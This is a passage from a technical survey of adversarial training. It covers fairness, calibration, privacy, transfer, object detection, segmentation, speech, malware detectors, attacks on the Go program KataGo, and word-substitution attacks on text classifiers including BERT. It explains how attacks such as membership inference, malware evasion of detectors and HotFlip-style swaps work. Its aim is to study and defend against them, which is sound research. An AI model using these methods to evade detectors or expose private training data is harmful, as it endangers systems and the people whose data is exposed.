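An attacker who can move every input by 1 in effect shifts each class towards the other by 1. At the old boundary, this more than triples the density of A, because A's tail is steep, but raises the density of B by only about 60%. The boundary with the lowest robust error is therefore further into B, at 0.24. It misclassifies 1.3% of clean inputs from A and 18.9% from B. The average clean error rises by only 1.6 percentage points, but the gap between the two classes' error rates grows from 7.3 points to 17.6. If the classes had equal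 spreads, the boundary would not have moved.

Xu and colleagues tried two ways to narrow the gap. The first, reweighting, gives a class more weight in the loss when its error on held-out images exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, here five points. The second trains the vulnerable classes with a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Average clean error | Worst-class clean error | Average robust error | Worst-class robust error |
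|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| Reweighting | 16.0% | 22.5% | 57.6% | 73.3% |
| Larger budgets | 16.9% | 24.9% | 51.9% | 75.5% |
| Both | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |

Reweighting removes a third of the worst class's clean error and raises the average clean error by only half a point. It works less well against attacks. When Xu and colleagues put more weight on the boundary error of the class "deer", that error fell but the clean error for deer rose. Training with a larger perturbation budget for deer reduced the boundary error without raising the clean error. Even when reweighting and larger budgets are combined, the PGD attack fools the network on about 70% of images in its worst class.

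The best evidence that robustness doesn't require such large gaps between classes comes from SVHN, a dataset of house-number images. Reweighting reduced worst-class clean error from 19.8% to 13.3% and average clean error from 9.4% to 7.9%, with almost no change in average robust error.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) confirmed the problem on a larger dataset in *Beyond Accuracy*. They examined 326 ImageNet models and found that adversarial training significantly worsened class balance, measured by how much accuracy and average confidence vary between classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) proposes a newer remedy that uses soft labels. *GF-Score* (2026) measures the gaps between classes in any trained model without attacking or retraining it.

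### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it is right on 80% of the images to which it assigns 80% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, also measured over-confidence, defined as a model's average confidence in its wrong answers. This differs from calibration error. A model that is right 90% of the time and always gives 90% confidence has an ECE of zero but an over-confidence of 0.9.

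Adversarial training probably lowers confidence because it keeps supplying images that the network gets wrong. An ordinary network soon classifies nearly all its training images correctly, and can then reduce its loss only by becoming more confident. Under attack, confident mistakes remain common, and cross-entropy penalizes them heavily. The KL term in TRADES can lower confidence further.

Grabinski and colleagues compared 71 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The robust models were consistently less over-confident, even on clean images. Under PGD, ordinary networks were more confident when wrong than when right, while the robust models' confidence still helped to identify their errors. On clean images and under Square Attack, confidence was about equally useful for identifying errors in both kinds of model.

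Their calibration figures are less convincing. They report a mean expected calibration error (ECE) on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary networks and 0.19 for robust ones. An ordinary network is right about 95% of the time and usually very confident, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy must be far below 0.67. Their formula allows versions of ECE that emphasize the worst groups, which may explain the figure. They also acknowledge that robust models are not always better calibrated, especially on clean data.

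Hesse and colleagues found the opposite trend on ImageNet, where calibration error tended to rise with adversarial training. Both results could be right if adversarial training lowers confidence, which would help an overconfident network and harm a well-calibrated one. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (Cheng, Modi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second case by searching for inputs on which a model is under-confident and adding them to adversarial training.

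Poor calibration can also make a model look robust. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tests for this by dividing the model's raw scores by a constant, called the temperature, chosen to fit its confidence to held-out data. This made attacks much more successful against over-confident models, but it didn't expose the false robustness of very under-confident ones.

### Confidence beyond the trained budget

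A robust model can be highly confident about unfamiliar images even if its average confidence is lower. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, point out that adversarial training pushes the model towards high confidence in the correct class everywhere within the budget but does not constrain its predictions outside it. Adversarial examples can therefore lie just beyond the budget. When they gradually blended a handwritten 2 into a 7, an adversarially trained network stayed highly confident along the whole path, including on blends that look like neither digit.

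Their alternative, CCAT, teaches the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. The target is a mixture of the correct label, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

λ = (1 − size of the perturbation / ε)^ρ

With ten classes and ρ = 10, the target probability for the correct class is 1 on a clean image, 0.41 when the perturbation is a tenth of the maximum allowed size, and 0.10 when it is half. Training also uses a different attack, which searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence. At test time, the system rejects inputs whose confidence is below a threshold, set so that it rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would classify correctly.

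Stutz and colleagues report that CCAT, trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, was more accurate than standard adversarial training on clean images and more robust to larger ℓ∞ perturbations and to attacks in other norms. It achieves this robustness by refusing to answer, which suits a system that can pass hard cases to a person. But an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working can still succeed by making it refuse.

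*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the standard objective, which minimizes the worst-case loss, does not explicitly enforce calibration under perturbation.

### Privacy

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training set. If a hospital trained the model on its patients' records, correctly identifying a record as a member reveals that the person was a patient there. The simplest attack guesses "member" whenever the model's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. When half the records tested are members, random guessing is right 50% of the time.

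Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, expected robust models to reveal more. Adversarial training makes predictions stable around each training image, but much of that stability doesn't carry over to new images, so members stand out. To test this, they varied the share of CIFAR-10 training images that the PGD attack altered:

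| Share altered | Clean test accuracy | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Correct membership guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.43% |
| Half | 87.78% | 75.85% | 43.23% | 67.20% |
| Three quarters | 86.68% | 88.34% | 45.66% | 71.07% |
| All | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 74.89% |

Guesses about whether an image was in the training set become more accurate as the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images widens. A stronger version of the inference attack perturbs the image with PGD, then checks the model's confidence. It was right 75.67% of the time on the fully robust network, and its advantage over random guessing was 3.5 times the best advantage on the ordinary network.

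Some classes are much more exposed than others. With a separate threshold for each class, the simple attack was right on 90.43% of cats but only 63.57% of cars, assuming CIFAR-10's usual label order. Robust networks also do worst on cats, so the same weak generalization may harm both fairness and privacy.

The strongest evidence that privacy and robustness don't inherently conflict comes from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Song and colleagues added a loss term that makes the statistics of the network's raw scores similar on clean and attacked images. The gap in robust accuracy between training and test images shrank from 29 points to three, and the share of correct membership guesses fell from 64.49% to 51.49%, barely better than chance. Robust test accuracy rose from 68.06% to 78.65%, but clean test accuracy fell by four points. On a set of face photographs, the same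 term reduced correct guesses only from 68.83% to 63.14%.

These averages may understate the danger to individuals. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (Song and Mittal, 2020) proposes a risk score for each record, because an attacker can pick out the most exposed records and be confident about those. However, early stopping and generated images both reduce memorization of the training set, so classifiers trained with them should reveal less than the networks of 2019. The image generator may itself reveal information about its own training data.

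### Learned features and transfer

The gradient of an ordinary network's output with respect to the image tends to look like noise, while a robust network's gradient often follows shapes that people recognize. The linear case suggests why. The gradient of a linear classifier's score is its list of weights, and adversarial training drops the weights on weak features. Earlier work cited in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that one can approximately reconstruct an image from a robust network's internal representation.

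Salman and colleagues tested whether such features are more useful for new tasks. Transfer learning reuses a network trained on one dataset, here ImageNet, for another. Fixed-feature transfer trains only a new linear classifier on top of the network, while full fine-tuning updates every weight. The table shows accuracy on five of their 12 target datasets.

| Target dataset | Fixed features, ordinary | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, ordinary | Fine-tuned, robust |
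|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29% | 95.50% | 97.72% | 98.70% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08% | 81.16% | 86.20% | 89.22% |
| Aircraft | 38.52% | 44.24% | 86.19% | 86.26% |
| Cars | 44.54% | 51.35% | 91.37% | 91.37% |
| Pets | 91.92% | 92.08% | 94.43% | 94.36% |

On average across all 12 datasets, the robust networks lead by about five points with fixed features but by less than one point after fine-tuning, so robust features are most useful when the rest of the network can't adapt.

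The large gains on CIFAR may come from enlarging its tiny images to ImageNet size, which turns each pixel into several and makes the differences between classes large compared with the training budget. The best ℓ2 budgets were 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large for the other datasets. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in every dataset to CIFAR's resolution before enlarging them, the differences between datasets largely disappeared. Tasks that depend on fine detail therefore probably need a smaller budget and gain less from robustness.

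### The superposition hypothesis

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) connects these features to the cause of adversarial examples. A layer with 20 units can hold only 20 features in perpendicular directions. If features are rarely active at the same time, the layer can hold many more in overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. Overlapping features interfere, but on ordinary inputs only a few are active, so the interference stays small.

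An attacker can make the interference add up by changing many features slightly. Suppose a layer holds 100 features and one of them, the target, has an overlap of 0.2 with each of the others. Changing each of the other 99 by 0.05 in the harmful direction changes the target by 99 × 0.05 × 0.2, or about 1. The whole change has an ℓ2 length of about 0.5, so it has twice the effect of a change of the same length to the target alone.

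Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks packed more of them into those units and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced the packing. This is good evidence about small networks because the experimenters know the true features and can control how often they occur.

For real networks the evidence is indirect. Gorton and Lewis fitted sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct a layer's activity from a few features at a time, to ResNet-18 models that Salman and colleagues had trained at several budgets. Reconstruction was more accurate for more robust models. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that a robust network's activity varies in fewer directions, which would make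 it easier to reconstruct regardless of the amount of superposition. They also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the last stage, which fits the hypothesis.

Gorton and Lewis can't control superposition in a real network, so they can't say how much of the network's vulnerability it causes. If superposition causes a large share, that would help explain why robust networks need more capacity, since they would lose a way of storing extra features.

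### What lower accuracy alone could explain

Some of these side effects might appear in any network that makes as many mistakes on clean images as a robust one does.

Robust training can improve transfer even though it lowers ImageNet accuracy. With one architecture, it reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.66% to 56.78% but raised fine-tuned accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96.08% to 97.27%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better, so the loss of accuracy probably makes robust networks transfer less well than they otherwise would.

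The privacy results also suggest that the training method matters. Clean test accuracy stays close to 87% in the last three rows of the membership table, while correct guesses rise by almost eight points. In another run by Song and colleagues, training with a budget of only 2/255 lowered clean test accuracy by 1.3 points but raised the best attack's success rate from 57.43% to 66.54%.

The effect on fairness is harder to separate from the general loss of accuracy. Adversarial training multiplied the clean error by 3.1 for cats and by 3.4 for cars, so much of the wider gap in percentage points could come from a general rise in error rates that were already unequal. However, average accuracy doesn't determine the size of the gap, since reweighting reduced the worst class's error by 11 points at nearly the same average. The two-Gaussian example also shows that the robust objective can widen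 the gap with little change in average error.

Adversarially trained networks are highly confident on inputs outside the perturbation budget because the training objective doesn't cover those inputs. Their lower confidence on clean images is weaker evidence that the method itself affects calibration, because any well-calibrated network that makes more mistakes should also be less confident. For both fairness and calibration, a better comparison would be an ordinary network weakened to the same clean accuracy, for instance by training it on fewer images.

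## Detection, segmentation, speech, malware and game-playing agents

Image classification suits adversarial training unusually well because each image has one correct label, a single smooth loss measures the error, and a norm budget is a tolerable approximation of the changes that preserve the label. Other tasks lack at least one of these properties, and applying the image method to them unchanged usually fails for that reason.

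| Task | In place of the label | What the attack tries to raise | Allowed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | A list of boxes, each with a class | Several losses at once | Pixel changes within a norm budget |
| Segmentation | A class for every pixel | Thousands of pixel losses | Pixel changes within a norm budget |
| Speech recognition | A sequence of words | The loss on the whole transcript | Sounds that a listener hardly notices |
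| Malware detection | Malicious or harmless | The classification loss | Any edit that leaves the program working |
| Game playing | A win | The program's chance of losing | Any legal move |

### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in an image and names the object. Its training loss is the sum of a classification loss for the names and a localization loss for the boxes. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (2019) found that the gradients of these two losses with respect to the image differed in size and agreed only partly in direction.

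Suppose the class loss has slopes of (3, 1, −2, 2) in four pixel values, and the box loss has slopes of (−1, 2, 1, 1). An attack on the sum of the losses moves the values up, up, down and up. If each value moves by one unit, the class loss rises by 8 but the box loss by only 1. An attack of the same size on the box loss alone would raise that loss by 5 and lower the class loss by 2. A detector trained on attacks on the sum would therefore be trained on few images that seriously disturb its boxes.

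*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) attacks the two losses separately and trains on only one of the resulting images, so that the conflicting gradients don't mix. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios* (2022) adds a third image, made by attacking the detector's score for whether a location contains any object, and keeps the most damaging of the three. It generates these images using FGSM from a random start to save compute, so it may also be prone to catastrophic overfitting.

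Choosing between single-loss attacks is a heuristic that only experiments can justify. The min-max objective requires attacking the same sum of losses that training minimizes. If the losses were linear, no single-loss attack could raise that sum more than an attack on the sum itself.

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022) reports that adversarial training keeps a detector from failing completely under attack, but greatly reduces its accuracy on both clean and attacked images. The detector still places boxes roughly correctly but misclassifies the objects in them. These errors also make the set of output boxes worse, because the detector uses class scores to choose which boxes to output.

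### Segmentation

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so a 500-by-500-pixel image has 250,000 labels. The attacker tries to change as many of them as possible with a single perturbation.

The usual attack loss, cross-entropy averaged over the pixels, is poorly suited to attacking segmentation models. The size of its gradient with respect to a pixel's scores is proportional to one minus the probability of the correct class. This factor is 0.99 for a pixel that the attack has already flipped and that has a probability of 0.01 left on the correct class, but only 0.10 for a pixel that is still correct at 0.90. The attack therefore uses much of its budget on pixels it has already flipped, which makes the model look more robust than it is.

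The perturbation that lowers a segmentation model's score the most can also depend on the metric. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels labeled correctly. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions of each class by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes. If a picture is 90% sky and 10% bird and the model labels everything as sky, pixel accuracy is 90%, but mIoU is 45%, the average of 90% for sky and 0% for bird.

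Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, built a set of attacks aimed at both metrics. They found that existing attacks had severely overestimated the robustness of segmentation models, and that earlier adversarially trained models were weak or not robust at all. AutoAttack had exposed the same problem in image classifiers three years earlier.

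They also found a better way to train, starting from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) that others had already trained adversarially on ImageNet, rather than from an ordinary network. This produced robust models on two standard datasets, PASCAL-VOC and ADE20K, in as little as a sixth of the training time. Robust features transfer well to new tasks, and it makes sense to learn them on images that are easier to label, since a person has to outline every object in a segmentation dataset.

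### Speech

Researchers score a speech recognizer by its word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "turn the lights off" and the transcript reads "turn lights on", one word is missing and one is wrong, so the error rate is 50%. The transcript also reverses the meaning, which the error rate doesn't measure. An attacker may care about a single word, or want a particular false sentence.

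A norm budget is a poor measure of which changes to a recording people can hear. Loud sounds mask quieter ones that are close in pitch and time, while even a faint hiss is audible in a pause. One limit for the whole recording is therefore too strict during speech and too loose during silence.

In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made a speech recognizer produce a sentence of their choice from every recording they tried. The added sound was on average 31 decibels quieter than the speech, roughly the difference between a quiet room and a person talking. Training on far more data hasn't removed the weakness. Olivier and Raj (2022) greatly raised the error rate of Whisper, a recognizer that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio, by adding sound 35 to 45 decibels quieter than the speech.

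In speech recognition, adversarial training has often aimed to reduce errors in ordinary noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) added FGSM examples to a recognizer's training data and tested it on Aurora-4, a set of recordings with background noise and different microphones. Combined with training on another model's outputs, the method reduced the word error rate by 23% relative to the baseline (for example, from 10% to 7.7%). Like AdvProp for images, it improved ordinary accuracy, but the result provides little evidence about resistance to noise designed by an attacker.

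### Malware

Malware detectors face real attackers, because malware writers want to evade them. The rule for which changes an attacker can make is also unusually clear. An altered program must still run and do its harm, and if it does, the label "malicious" still applies.

Norm budgets are poorly suited to malware because the size of a change to a program's bytes is a poor guide to its effect on the program's behaviour. Bytes take values from 0 to 255, as pixels do, but neighbouring values have unrelated meanings. On ordinary PC processors, the byte 116 can mean "jump if equal" and 117 "jump if not equal", so changing a byte by 1 can reverse a program's logic, while adding thousands of bytes that never run can leave its behaviour unchanged.

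Many malware detectors use a list of features instead of raw bytes. Each feature records whether the program makes a certain request to the operating system. Suppose there are five features and a malicious program has (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). To keep the program working, the attacker may add requests but not remove the two it needs, which leaves eight possible lists. A budget of one change allows six lists, including the original. Two of these are unusable because they delete a needed request, and the budget excludes four of the eight lists the attacker could use.

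*Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) kept the min-max objective of Mądry and colleagues but restricted the inner search to altered programs that still function. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) tested four defences against twelve attacks. Of the defences borrowed from image classification, only adversarial training worked well.

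Malware detectors that read raw bytes are harder to train adversarially because valid alterations are slow to produce. Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, sped up that step enough to make the training practical. In the best case, it cut a leading attack's success rate from 90% to 5%. Training on randomly altered files didn't protect against the strongest attacks. Training on low-effort versions of an attack usually protected against the full version, which helps because the full version may be too slow to run at every update.

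*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) adversarially trains a malware detector that reads reports of what a program does when it runs. Gradients help little here, because a gradient-based change to the report rarely corresponds to any program that could exist. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose among edits to the program itself, so every training example is feasible. After a few rounds of retraining, the attack's success rate fell to 0%. That figure covers only the edits the method could choose from, and a malware author may find others.

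### Attackers in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The actions have no correct labels, and an attacker can interfere at several points.

**Altered observations.** The attacker changes what the agent sees but not its actual situation, for instance by adding small errors to a robot's sensor readings. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that copying adversarial training from image classification was ineffective on many tasks. This is probably because the agent's actions determine its training data, so an agent under constant attack may never reach the situations it needs to learn from. Their alternative penalizes changes in the agent's choice of action when its observation shifts within the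 attacker's budget, much as TRADES does for class probabilities. It made three standard learning algorithms considerably more robust and sometimes improved their performance without an attacker.

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to walk or balance while a second agent learned to push them off course. The two took turns training. The robots then coped better with changes in mass and friction that they had not met in training. The attacker here serves mostly to prepare a robot for the differences between a simulator and the real world.

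In a game, the attacker may be the other player, limited by the rules rather than by a norm. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, consider this more realistic than an attacker who tampers with the board. They discuss an attack that misled a Go program by adding two stones to the position, and argue that anyone who could force moves on an opponent would have easier ways to win.

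### How weak players beat a superhuman Go program

KataGo is the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search uses the network to look ahead. KataGo plays better when it examines more positions per move, which are called visits. It learned by playing against itself, which already resembles adversarial training, but a copy of KataGo has the same weaknesses and is unlikely to exploit them.

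Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with weak early versions and moving to stronger ones as the attacker began to win. The attacker could query KataGo's network but had no access to its weights.

Wang and colleagues trained an attacker for only 20.4 GPU-days (days of work for one V100 graphics processor). It won 99.9% of games against the Go program KataGo, playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game. They then added a rule that restricted KataGo's passing, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. Repeating the training against the patched program produced an entirely different attacker, which gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring.

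This "cyclic" attacker won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is well above human strength. At ten million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. For most of a game that KataGo goes on to lose, its estimated chance of winning is above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

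The attacker took 2,223 GPU-days to train. Wang and colleagues estimate this at 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, while a later study, with a higher estimate of KataGo's compute, puts it at 10%. A person can copy the attack without any compute. One member of the team, an expert Go player, learned it from the game records and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

### Three defences

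KataGo's developer responded to the attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a longer version of this defence and two others. For one, iterated adversarial training, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo against it. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The other defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer,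 which can relate distant points directly.

| Defended program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's compute, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | New attacker, no ring | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
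| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of training | New attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier attacker that the new one started from, so they overstate the compute needed for an update. The attacker that beat the May 2024 program took 3,671 GPU-days in total, but 3,378 of those went into its predecessor. The remaining 293 are less than 1% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the program it beat. The 467% figure is misleading for the same reason. The transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days, and adapting the old attacker to it took about 409.

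After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo nearly always beat every earlier attacker in the series when it had enough search. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the training also made KataGo weaker against its original version, which won 66% of their games at 4,096 visits. A perfect Go player would be both strong and robust, so this loss of strength seems to come from the training method rather than a fundamental conflict between the two. Part of the clean accuracy that image classifiers lose may have the same cause.

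### Why the patches did not generalize

The ring attacks look much alike to a person and are equally easy to answer, but they seem to be many separate problems for the network. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, KataGo's developer explains that these positions vary in the size of the ring, the stones inside it, the groups racing to capture one another, and much else, so the number of combinations is enormous. An attacker that has found one combination that works has no reason to look for others, so training against that attacker repairs one weakness among many.

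Ordinary self-play doesn't fix these weaknesses because rings, which are groups of stones that form a loop, hardly ever occur in it. A comment under *Go has been un-solved* estimates that they appeared in far fewer than a few tenths of a percent of games before the patch. Raising the share to a few tenths of a percent changed KataGo's evaluations dramatically within two months, though only for some kinds of ring. The network evidently doesn't generalize from capturing ordinary groups to capturing rings.

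The attacker that doesn't use rings instead induces KataGo to give away two stones in a position where an obscure rule against repetition then forbids the natural recapture. The developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not depend on the rule, probably because the rule almost never matters. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so additional search corrects it far more easily than the mistakes caused by ring attacks.

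Before the transformer experiment, a plausible explanation was that convolutional networks judge whether a group is safe by a local procedure that fails on large loops. The transformer's defeat is strong evidence that this is not the sole cause. Self-play and deep learning in general remain possible causes. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents. They also suggest finding ways to produce attackers with less compute, because the attacks in their nine rounds took 18 times as much compute as the defence.

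*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers and reduces the old attack's probability of success from 70.44% to 23.91%. The test used 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, so it measures resistance to a known attacker. All the adversarially trained versions of KataGo had also passed that kind of test before someone trained a new attacker against them.

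## Text classifiers and human adversaries

The rules of Go determine which moves an attacker can make and who has won, but no such rules exist for rewriting a sentence. Some rewrites change the meaning, and often only a human reader can tell which ones. Adversarial training for text therefore needs either a restricted set of edits that probably preserve meaning, or people who write and check the altered texts themselves.

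### Valid and invalid substitutions

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues attacked a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. One negative review read: "'enigma' is a good name for a movie this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable." They replaced "good" with "terrific". The substitution is valid because the classifier's prediction changed while the review remained negative. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" should also change the prediction, but it changes the correct label too, so training on the altered sentence with its old label would teach the classifier a mistake.

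A norm budget can't separate a word substitution that preserves a text's meaning from one that reverses it. Both change one word, and opposites such as "good" and "bad" often have similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

Words are also discrete, so no word lies a tiny step away from "good". The gradient with respect to a word's embedding gives a direction that raises the loss, but a step in that direction usually ends at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. FreeLB and SMART train on such points anyway.

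Trying every combination of real-word substitutes is infeasible. If each of N words has M possible substitutes, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered texts. For 20 words with five substitutes each, that is about 3.7 quadrillion.

### Searching for damaging text

HotFlip uses the gradient to rank swaps between real tokens. The input has an entry for every token that could stand in each position, set to 1 for the token that is there and 0 for the rest. The estimated rise in loss from replacing token a with token b is

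∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

If the slope is 0.2 for "good" and 0.9 for "terrific", the estimate for replacing "good" with "terrific" is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for every possible swap in the text. To make several swaps, the attack uses beam search, which keeps the few most promising altered texts after each swap and extends those. The estimates can be wrong because a swap is a large change and the slope describes only small ones.

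Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a word swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded very common words such as "the". Under these rules, one or two swaps fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. Swapping characters is much easier, because people can still read text with typing errors. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed a classifier's label from "World" to "Science/Technology", with 95% confidence.

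They also trained the news classifier on character swaps:

| Training | Clean error | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Swaps found by random trial | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Noise added to character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real swaps protects better than training with noise on the embeddings, but the attack still succeeds more than two-thirds of the time. To save time, the training attack made all its swaps after a single gradient calculation, which made it weaker than the attack used for testing.

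Other attacks begin with a list of synonyms for each word. A greedy search ranks the words by their influence on the classifier and replaces them one at a time. A genetic search varies and recombines a population of altered texts and keeps the most damaging. According to *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), the best-known version first uses a language model to remove substitutes that don't suit the surrounding words. Both searches work without gradients but have to query the classifier many times for each text.

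### The region between synonyms

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, turned each word's synonym list into a continuous region that a gradient attack can search. The region is the convex hull of the embeddings of the word and its synonyms, which is the set of all their weighted averages with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose each word's embedding had only two numbers, with "good" at (0, 0), "fine" at (2, 0) and "great" at (0, 2). The convex hull of these three points is a triangle with an area of 2. The smallest upright box around them has an area of 4, and the smallest circle centred on "good" that reaches the other two has an area of 12.6. Earlier defences used boxes and balls, so they also had to handle many points that don't resemble any synonym.

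The attack adjusts the word weights by gradient steps. It could end with equal weights on three words, which is not a real substitution, so Dong and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the entropy of the weights. The entropy is 1.10 for three equal weights, 0.39 for weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and zero when one word has all the weight. For a convolutional network trained on IMDB film reviews, the penalty raised accuracy under a greedy attack from 61.6% to 75.7%. The network's weights are then updated using a KL term like the one in TRADES.

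The table gives the results on IMDB for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word. The box method calculates a bound on the loss over the whole box instead of searching for an attack.

| Training | Clean | Genetic attack | Greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Ball | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| Box | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 83.2% | 72.5% | 66.7% |
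| Convex hull | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |

Hull training lowers clean accuracy by six points but raises accuracy under attack by almost 80. Much of the robustness is in the embeddings. An LSTM trained normally on fixed embeddings from the robust model kept 73.4% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 7.9% with standard embeddings. However, the attacks in these tests used the same synonym lists as the training, so the figures don't measure robustness to other substitutes. *Less is More* (2023) keeps the hull but uses word frequency instead of the gradient, shifting weight towards synonyms that make rarer word sequences.

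### A2T

A2T (attacking to training) uses real altered texts and is designed to produce them quickly enough for training. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, started from TextFooler, a greedy attack that measures each word's influence by deleting it, which requires a forward pass per word. A2T instead ranks all the words with one gradient calculation, and it uses a smaller language model to check that the meaning is preserved. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

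That is still six seconds per review, far too slow to repeat at every weight update. Yoo and Qi therefore run their attacks only before each epoch and stop when the adversarial examples number 20% of the training set. At the success rate they measured before adversarial training, the first epoch on IMDB would need about 9,300 attacks, which would take more than 15 hours on one processor.

The table shows results for the language model BERT before and after A2T training. The SNLI dataset consists of sentence pairs, and the other datasets consist of reviews.

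| Dataset | Success of A2T's attack | Success of TextFooler | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 42.9% → 12.7% | 85.0% → 66.0% | 93.97% → 94.49% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 20.9% → 13.2% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 85.40% → 85.61% |
| Yelp | 25.4% → 11.5% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 96.34% → 96.68% |
| SNLI | 53.3% → 15.6% | 97.5% → 92.2% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

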